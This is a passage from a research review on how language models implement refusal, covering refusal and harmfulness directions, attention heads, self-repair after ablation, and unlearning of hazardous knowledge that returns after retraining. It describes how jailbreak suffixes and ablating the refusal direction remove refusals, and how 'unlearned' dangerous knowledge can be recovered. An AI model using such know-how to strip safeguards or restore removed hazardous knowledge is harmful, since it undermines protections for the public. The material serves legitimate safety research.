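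This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. But the effects add up, as in an ADDER gate. Each direction seems to carry part of the refusal signal, and none keeps refusal fully intact without the others. The definition also covers only whether λ and μ affect each other, so both could still feed the same later decision, as b₁ and b₂ do in the toy model.

Wollschläger and colleagues also note that their search may have missed mechanisms that work differently, because they optimised all their directions on the same target responses.

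### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such mistakes to distinguish the representation of harmfulness from that of refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, a few template tokens later.

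At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of harmful requests that it went on to answer tended to cluster with those of other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they clustered with those of requests the model answers. Harmless requests that the model refused tended to cluster with other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and with refused requests by the end of the prompt. So the representation at the end of the instruction mostly reflects harmfulness, while the one at the end of the prompt mostly reflects the decision to refuse.

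Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell the two directions apart. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

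The second result is harder to interpret because the refusal direction might also promote "No", which is itself a refusal-like word. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether the direction had failed to produce a real refusal in this test. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves it unchanged.

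The harmfulness signal seems to feed the refusal signal rather than duplicate it. Some jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, and the model answers. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports something similar for harmful requests in several languages with less training data. A probe can still detect the harm in these requests, but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to trigger a refusal. In these cases, recognizing harm did not work as a backup, and neither did the moral information that survived in OLMo-3.

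The chain also seems to narrow towards the end, as Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in late layers.

Separate directions can also fail together when one cause weakens both. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions each, keeping the intent the same but varying the wording from blunt to indirect. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once in eight tries, compared with 340 of the indirect ones. For the 344 requests that it refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, the softer wording lowered the harmfulness reading by 3.8 standard deviations and also lowered the refusal reading.

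### Eleven kinds of refusal

The 11 directions that Joad and colleagues computed for different kinds of refusal differ by more than sampling noise. A direction recomputed from fresh prompts of the same kind had a cosine similarity of about 0.96 to 0.99 with the original, compared with typically 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for different kinds. In Gemma-2-9B the directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete questions and over-refusal were almost perpendicular (−0.06).

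Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B along each direction. They chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse nearly everything. This is weak evidence that the directions have the same effect, because refusal rates cannot rise above 100%. Results at lower strengths are more informative, and the table shows three of them for Gemma.

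| Direction | Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Treating the model as human | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treating the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |

The two directions give different results at equal strength, but doubling the strength of the weaker one brings it to almost the same trade-off as the stronger one. One would expect this if both directions act on the same mechanism, but one has a stronger effect. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen, which left both rates close to their starting point of 50%.

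The wording of the refusal did change with the direction. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete questions replied that it didn't understand. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as human, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal the researchers classified. Llama and Qwen followed this pattern less closely.

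The ablation results are less tidy. Ablating a safety direction in Gemma nearly abolished safety refusals but left many refusals of unclear or unsupported requests. Llama and Qwen mostly showed the same pattern, except that refusals of incomplete questions fell to 11% and 15%. (The researchers had chosen the test prompts because Gemma refused them, so the figures for the other two models are less reliable.)

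Ablating most of the single-category directions stopped only 0% to 14% of Gemma's refusals on a shared set of prompts. Adding one direction is therefore enough to cause refusal, but ablating it usually leaves refusal in place. An OR gate would produce the same results, so they seem to be evidence for spare copies.

There is a simpler explanation. Suppose the switch reads a signal of strength s along a direction w, and a researcher works with a direction r whose cosine similarity to w is c. Adding a units along r raises the reading by ac. Ablating r lowers the reading from s to

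s(1 − c²)

If c is 0.5, steering along r works at half strength, so doubling the push compensates. But ablating r leaves 75% of the signal, possibly enough to trigger a refusal. If c is 0.95, ablation leaves only about 10%. An imprecise direction can therefore pass the steering test and fail the ablation test even if the model has no spare copy of the feature. The two directions in the table have a cosine similarity of 0.41, which roughly fits the doubling.

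Another result for Gemma supports this explanation. A direction estimated from a different selection of safety prompts stopped 76% of refusals overall and 96% of those in the safety and content-policy group, so one direction captures nearly all of whatever produces Gemma's safety refusals. The evidence for Llama is less clear, since even the most effective type of direction stopped only about 73% of its safety refusals on average. Either the estimates missed the direction that controls refusal, or some of Llama's refusals depend on a different mechanism.

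Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features shared across 11 kinds of refusal. At each of three layers in Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features for each kind by how much more often each feature was active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists.

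This shared core helps explain why the 11 directions act alike when added. The overlap is probably somewhat inflated, because most of the lists used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. Any entry with unusually low activation on those prompts would rank highly in all of those lists. But steering with ten top-ranked entries per category also raised refusal, while random entries had a much weaker and less regular effect.

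### Which weights carry refusal

Directions describe a model's activations. To find which weights produce them, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into counterparts with the same architecture but no safety training. The largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained version of a DeepSeek reasoning model. The researchers chose 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered, so copying no weights gives 0 refusals and copying all of them gives 100. They chose 100 harmless prompts in a similar way to measure how much over-refusal the copied weights also transferred.

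| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLPs, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

The MLPs accounted for most of the refusal and most of the over-refusal, but neither set of weights was enough on its own. The two transplants produced at most 69 refusals between them, so refusing at least 31 of the prompts required a combination of weights.

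Zong and colleagues also divided the MLPs into seven blocks of four layers. The best single block (layers 8–11) restored 13 refusals and the others between 4 and 11, so the blocks are not spare copies, any one of which should restore most of the refusals. Adding layers 16–19 to layers 8–11 raised the count to 29, more than the sum of their separate counts. The count peaked at 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 with the seventh. So the blocks depend on one another and sometimes interfere.

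Layers 8–11 ranked first in all six searches that Zong and colleagues ran, across two pairs of models and three sets of harmful prompts. This is limited evidence that refusal is stored in a single location. In two of the searches, these layers tied with other blocks on refusals and won on a tie-break that counted other safe answers. In the second pair of models, which use the Llama architecture, no single block restored more than 2 of 30 refusals. A transplant also shows only which weights help to install refusal in a model without safety training, not whether the safety-trained model would stop refusing without them.

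Other researchers have looked for individual neurons and attention heads involved in safety. Zong and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, which found that about 3% of a model's parameters were critical for safety and that safety was easier to separate from general usefulness in MLPs than in attention. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) scales the activations of individual attention heads and measures how the model's judgements of harmfulness change, to test whether each head helps the model recognise harm or carry out the refusal.

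In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that write most strongly to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the user's instruction. When they appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to prevent refusal, the heads attended to the suffix instead and their combined contribution to refusal dropped sharply. Because the suffix disrupted the heads together, having eight of them gave little protection against it. The test covered one model and one suffix.

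These heads may be consistent with the transplant study, in which attention weights carried little refusal, because a transplant measures only what safety training changed. Refusal may also use heads that the base model already had, and training could change the MLPs that supply those heads with information while leaving the heads mostly unchanged.

### Evidence that would count against one switch

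We cannot tell from the number of refusal directions how many could each keep refusal working without the others, and none of these studies found one that clearly can.

Even if ablating one direction removes refusal, individual components may still hold spare copies of it. Suppose two components each suffice for refusal but always become active together, one writing along b₁ and the other along b₂. Harmful requests then sit at (1, 1) in the plane of b₁ and b₂, and ablating the diagonal direction between them moves those requests to (0, 0), which removes both copies at once. These components would protect refusal against accidental damage to either one, but not against someone who ablates the diagonal.

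A more direct test would ablate the best shared direction at every layer and then steer along a candidate backup. If the model refused coherently, the candidate would be able to produce refusal without the shared direction. A second test would start with a model whose safety refusals survive the ablation of any single direction, and look for two directions that form an OR gate, where either one is enough to produce refusal. Finding such a pair in an ordinarily trained model would refute the one-switch explanation for that model. Fail-closed alignment tries to create this kind of redundancy by training a model to keep refusing when it loses a refusal direction.

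The Llama refusals that survived ablation would be a good place to look for redundancy, as would models that reason in writing, where the reasoning text carries a partly separate refusal signal. Larger models are also an open question, since Joad and colleagues tested only models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and note that models above 70 billion may have more redundant circuitry. They also cite work on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until earlier refusal features are suppressed. If hydra features can restore refusal by themselves, they are real spares, and testing only the intact model would miss them.

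## Why a model's output partly recovers after ablation

A model may still refuse after an ablation because it has a spare copy of the refusal mechanism, but there are other explanations. One is self-repair. When a researcher removes one component of a transformer, later components receive a different input and change their own outputs, which often restores part of what the removal took away. Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, unlike the return of removed knowledge after further training.

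For an attention head, it works like this:

1. The researcher replaces the head's output with zeros (zero ablation), with its average output over many prompts (mean ablation), or with its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation).
2. The residual stream now lacks what the head would have written for this prompt.
3. Later heads and MLPs read the altered stream and write something different.
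4. The model's prediction changes by less than the head's original contribution.

### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's output adds a definite amount to each logit. That amount is the component's direct effect. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the final logit after all later components have responded. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap between the two:

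self-repair = change in logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The same amount of self-repair can arise in very different ways. The table shows two toy models in which head A promotes refusal and a later component responds to A. The refusal score is the logit of a word that begins a refusal minus the logit of a word that begins an answer.

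| | Head A | Later component | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, intact | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Model 1, A ablated | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Model 2, intact | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| Model 2, A ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models lose 1 point instead of 3, so both show a self-repair of 2 points. In model 1, the later component starts promoting refusal when A is ablated. In model 2, the later component had been cancelling part of A's output, and without A it has nothing to cancel. Nothing in model 2 promotes refusal after the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction and calls the cancelling "erasure".

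### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-documented case came from GPT-2 small, tested on sentences about Mary and John in which the model should name the person who receives the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. On average, the model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one. When the researchers mean-ablated all three heads at once, this margin fell by only 5%.

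They then searched the ablated model for heads that now affected the output directly, and called the eight with the strongest effect "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues suspected that these backups came from dropout during training. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not necessary by finding similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and resample-ablated one layer at a time.

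"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that removing an attention layer often made a later one contribute more to the model's preferred answer. In the paper's examples, layer 20 partly made up for the loss of an earlier layer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which lowered the preferred answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

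In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Because that figure combines the two arrangements in the toy models, it doesn't measure backup capacity alone. Each response's share of the recovery also changed with depth. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the recovery came from MLPs erasing less.

It isn't clear why training would produce the Hydra effect, because a model in normal use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and would therefore favor networks that can tolerate the damage.

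### Recovery when suppression stops

Some attention heads also lower the logit of the model's preferred answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained one such head, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

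In the Mary and John sentences, the name movers promote "Mary", which also appeared earlier, so head 10.7 suppresses it even though it is correct. When the name movers are ablated, head 10.7 has less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in later heads to head 10.7 and another head like it. A researcher who saw only the small drop in the final margin could credit all of the recovery to backups.

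Rushing and Nanda found that individual MLP neurons also compensate for an ablated head. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in its layer often made up for a tenth or more of the head's direct effect. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head's effect and did so less once the head was ablated. But the neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the recovery on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

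### Rescaling and noise

Part of the recovery needs no response from any head or neuron. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains gets larger. If no later component responds, Rushing and Nanda's formula for the change is

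change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation raises the scale by 2%, so S/S′ = 1.02. The first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component compensated for the head.

Averaged over many layers, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough guide because the fractions vary so much. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, zero ablation always enlarged the remaining stream, while resample ablation did so on about 91% of tokens. This kind of recovery does little for a safety feature, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves them in the same order. If ablation has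 raised an answer's logit above a refusal's, rescaling at the final step cannot reverse that.

The earlier studies used narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary training text, and found self-repair in many later heads. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the ablation, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have one simple explanation.

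The iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves the model's current prediction, may partly explain this recovery. Several attention heads might be able to make the same improvement, with the later ones needed only if the earlier ones haven't made it, so a later head could take over when an earlier one is ablated. This fits the backup name movers, some of which copy names in other kinds of text without any ablation. It fits less well with heads that continue repeated sequences, which do not seem to undergo self-repair.

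### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed a more unified account in *Every Ablation is a Dose*. They argue that later components always respond in proportion to an earlier component's signal, rather than switching on when that component fails, and that an ablation only makes this response visible.

An ordinary ablation cannot test this, because it compares only two states, intact and ablated. The researchers therefore changed the signal in steps. They had four chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judge whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the study calls the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict.

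Suppose a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the average of the two and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, so it is the same for both. A dose of −1 sets it to its value for the other statement in the pair.

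Standard ablations may not set a neuron to a neutral value. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one. Zero ablation on the true statement then gives a dose of −1, the neuron's value on the false statement, so it inserts the signal for "false" instead of removing the signal for "true". If the activations are 5 and 3, zero ablation gives a dose of −4, far outside the neuron's range on those two statements. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average across a balanced set of statements, but the dose can be far from 0 on particular pairs.

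At each dose, the researchers measured how much each later direction contributed to the correct verdict. They gave the direction the value it takes on the partner statement, in the same altered model, and recorded how much of the preference for the correct verdict disappeared. They describe the results with a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here E is the direction's contribution, "own" is its contribution at dose 0, and γ is the strength of its response to the core. In the study's terms, a direction with positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with negative γ is a counterweight, which works against that signal.

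A counterweight can look just like a dormant backup. If own is 0.4 and γ is −0.4, the two cancel in the intact model, so the direction seems idle. The table compares this counterweight with a hypothetical backup that switches on only when the core's signal is gone.

| Dose | Counterweight | Reserve that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

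The two differ only at the intermediate dose, which an ordinary ablation skips.

### How well the lines fit

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that lay after the core and whose weights promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. These 68 directions therefore respond to the core, though not necessarily linearly.

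To test the shape of the dose response separately, the researchers fitted lines to the results at doses 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variation (R²). But the new doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve through the same three points predicted the results better. The results therefore support a smooth and roughly proportional response, not an exact linear law. Each point is also an average over hundreds of statement pairs, so the response could look smooth even if a direction switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

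The model's weights are more direct evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. In the four models, a later component's measured response tended to be stronger when the direction it reads more closely matched the direction the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Versions of the models without chat training showed the same kind of response, so chat training did not create it.

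One neuron in Mistral, with fitted values own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40, illustrates the release of a standing opposition. In the intact model it contributes −0.79, which works against the correct verdict. At dose 0 it still opposes the correct verdict, but more weakly, contributing −0.39. The opposition disappears only near dose −1, where the core signals the wrong verdict. The study's main examples in the other three models also still opposed the correct verdict at dose 0. Removing the core's signal weakened their opposition but did not make them a second source of the correct verdict.

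Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether rescaling could explain the effect, using one counterweight in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the test swapped one activation for another, and a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way a deletion usually does.

The researchers repeated the experiment on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the core could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had called five of them backups. The strongest was head 10.7, the copy suppressor, with a slope of −0.89 compared with −0.13 for the next. Of the other three heads, two barely responded. The third, the other suppressing head, responded along a curve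 that became a straight line when the researchers also controlled head 10.7, which suggests that the signal reached it largely through head 10.7.

So far the account is based on one true-or-false task and one circuit in a small, old model. It covers doses from −1 to 1, and responses level off beyond that range. The researchers also chose directions with a readable link to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of a network.

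### Dormant backups or counterweights?

In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues interpret the same GPT-2 circuit differently, describing the backup heads as dormant until the name movers fail. On their prompts, ablating the name movers reduced the margin for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

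To check whether the backups caused the recovery, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the recovery is real and the backups account for part of it.

But the backups as a group already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so the results do not show that a fully dormant reserve switched on. Their contribution also grew as the researchers removed more of the name movers, as a proportional response would predict. The two studies mostly disagree about how to describe the heads before the ablation. A head whose contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.3 helps preserve the output under either description, while one that moves from −0.8 to −0.4 only hinders it less.

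Gong and colleagues also offer a practical way to find backup heads. They ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known components, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding the normalisation fixed raised this to 98%, so rescaling did not produce the result. When the researchers instead removed three unrelated heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

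The method worked less well outside this circuit. In tests on four kinds of mechanism, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.12 with the repair each head provided. It also requires removing a known set of components first, so a developer who has not found the main source of a safety feature cannot use it to find the backups.

### What recovery means for refusal

Rescaling or a released counterweight could explain why a model recovers part of its tendency to refuse after an ablation, even if it has no second copy of the refusal mechanism. To show that a later component is a real spare, a developer must show that it can produce refusals without the first one, as in an OR gate. Freezing the later component during the ablation shows whether the recovery depends on it, but model 2 in the toy example would pass that test too, because its later component would keep subtracting 2 points and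 the refusal score would fall to −2.

A component can contribute to a model's output even if ablating it changes nothing. Another component may produce the same effect without it, as in an OR gate, or a component that was counteracting it may weaken by the same amount. A developer trying to shrink a chat model might remove two such components after testing each alone, and lose refusals that remained intact in both tests.

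The experiments on self-repair used names, facts and ordinary text, and the main experiments on refusal were not designed to detect it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that ablating the refusal direction at every layer reduced refusal rates in four models from 92–99% to 2–6%. Later components may have written the direction back, but the ablation would have removed it again at the next layer. Ablating the direction only at the final layer, where no later layer could compensate, also eliminated refusal. These results suggest that little repair reaches the output through other directions. They do not show how much repair occurs along the refusal direction itself when only one head or layer fails.

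A more informative experiment would ablate a single head that writes to the refusal direction, at several strengths, and measure how later components respond. The eight such heads that Arditi and colleagues identified in Qwen 1.8B would be an obvious place to start. The same method could test whether the "hydra" features reported for refusal are reserves or counterweights.

The measured effect of partially ablating refusal also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into components and ablates some of them. In one test at layer 31, formal refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 75% of responses. Another 15% were deflections, which changed the subject or reframed the request, and 10% were neither. A test that counted phrases such as "I cannot" would have recorded the deflections as successful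 attacks. The deflections may reflect self-repair, but they could also come from parts of the refusal mechanism that the ablation missed.

### Recovering from steering in the middle of an answer

Self-repair in the earlier experiments took place while the model computed a single token. A model can also recover over the course of an answer, because it reads its own earlier words as it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by asking models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated subject. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering continued.

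Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in only 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The measure counted only explicit restarts, so it missed responses in which the model gradually returned to the subject without comment. The comparison also cannot show whether the largest model differed because of its size, design or training.

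The model seems to restart mostly in response to the text of its answer. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. Its corrections also succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. The model can therefore detect that an answer has gone wrong without detecting the change in its activations.

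It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers compared three continuations under the same steering. The average relevance score was 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The correction may be more useful context than an ordinary passage, or it may engage other mechanisms in the model.

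McKenzie and colleagues found 26 sparse-autoencoder features associated with a model correcting itself after drifting off the subject. Ablating them lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating random features did not lower it. Instructing the model to stop and return to the subject whenever it drifted raised the rate to 14.8%. Training a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

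This kind of recovery could help a model resist an attacker who steers it away from refusing. It could equally weaken steering that a developer uses to make the model safer, since the model cannot distinguish the two. McKenzie and colleagues tested neither case. Their steering pushed answers off topic, which is easy to notice in the text, whereas a harmful answer to a harmful request can stay on topic.

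## Why removed knowledge returns with further training

Unlike self-repair, which happens while a model's weights stay fixed, lost knowledge can also return when the weights change. A developer may train a model until it no longer answers questions about a dangerous subject, then find that a little more training brings the answers back, sometimes even when that training uses other material. This relearning matters most for models with published weights. It could happen because the developer deleted one copy of the knowledge and missed another, but that is only one of several possible causes.

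### What unlearning changes

Most unlearning methods are a kind of training. Gradient ascent, the simplest, adjusts the weights to make chosen text less likely. Gradient difference does the same while training normally on other text, which limits the damage to the rest of the model's knowledge. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activations instead of its output. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced RMU along with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

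RMU needs two collections of text: a forget set about the subject to remove, and a retain set about things the model should still know. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u of length 1, keeps both fixed, and trains the model to make this quantity small:

L = mean of ‖h − c u‖² over the forget set + α × mean of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer and h₀ is its value before unlearning. The number c sets how far away the target lies, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. The first term pushes the activations for all forget-set text towards one meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for retain-set text close to h₀.

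Suppose two biology questions have activations (3, 1) and (1, 4), and unlearning trains both toward the target (20, −15). Once both activations are close to the target, later layers receive almost the same input for each question and can no longer produce different answers. But the later weights that used to turn (3, 1) into the right answer may not have changed. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as disturbing activations only within a small window of MLP layers, which means much of the stored knowledge could survive elsewhere.

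Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested a close relative of RMU that adds a large random vector to the forget-set activations. In Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about chance for four-option questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. Adding a direction for truthfulness instead of a random one worked almost as well (28.2%), but training the model to ablate a random direction hardly worked (50.2%). So the method seems to work by drowning out the signals that later layers use, whichever direction the added vector points in.

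### Measuring what comes back

If a researcher retrains a model on some facts and then tests it on the same facts, accuracy will rise even if the model never knew them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this with a test in four steps:

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them at random into two groups, T and V.
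2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Retrain the model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Since T does not teach the facts in V, any that return must still have been in the weights. The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Under that definition, if unlearning had removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights would differ only by chance from those of a model that had originally learned 1949 instead.

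Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, with RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They unlearned three sets of facts that the model had picked up in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. They unlearned from plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They then calculated a recovery rate:

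recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

Retraining the original model as well prevents gains from general practice with the test from being counted as recovery. Among versions that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the material they were meant to retain, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method.

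The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge the attacker recovered, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, random guessing would score 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. Most of the knowledge was still there by either measure.

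To check that T does not teach V, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T. When they taught a model these facts and then used unlearning to remove them, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Knowledge added by a short round of extra training may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so tests that use invented facts can make unlearning look better than it is.

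Deeb and Roger also hid birthdays in a model on purpose. They taught the facts while training only the first half of the layers, then unlearned them while training only the second half, so the weights that had learned the facts could not change. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, and high recovery is strong evidence that knowledge remained. However, Deeb and Roger warn that the test might fail if a model hid each fact in a different place, so low recovery is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

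Invented facts cannot serve as a control for knowledge from pretraining. The control has to be a second model that never saw the relevant documents. Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining, but a year later O'Brien and colleagues did filter pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They present the result as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. A filtered model is also the natural benchmark for unlearning. If a filtered model and an unlearned model get the same retraining, and the unlearned model regains much more than the filtered one learns, the difference comes from knowledge that unlearning left behind.

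The comparison is fair only if both models have similar knowledge of neighbouring subjects. If the filter also removed ordinary microbiology, the second model would have less to build on and would relearn slowly for a reason unrelated to storage. A filter that missed some of the target material would make it relearn faster.

### Four explanations for a fast return

Suppose a model stored a fact mainly at location A, possibly with a copy at location B. After unlearning, the model no longer states the fact, but after some retraining it does again. This could happen in at least four ways, each of which leads to different predictions.

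| Explanation | Held-out facts | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| The fact stayed at A and unlearning only blocked the output | Return | Getting round the block restores the answer without retraining |
| Unlearning erased A but a copy at B survived | Return | Disabling B before retraining prevents the return, while disabling A makes no difference |
| Both are gone, but nearby knowledge makes the fact quick to rebuild | Stay lost | A model that never learned the fact learns it just as quickly |
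| Retraining restores a general format for answering | Return | Unrelated facts in the same format work, and related facts in another format do not |

Deeb and Roger's results count against the third explanation as the main cause, because the model could not have rebuilt the held-out facts in V from anything in T. But their test cannot show whether the original knowledge was blocked or a copy of it survived, since the held-out facts would return in either case.

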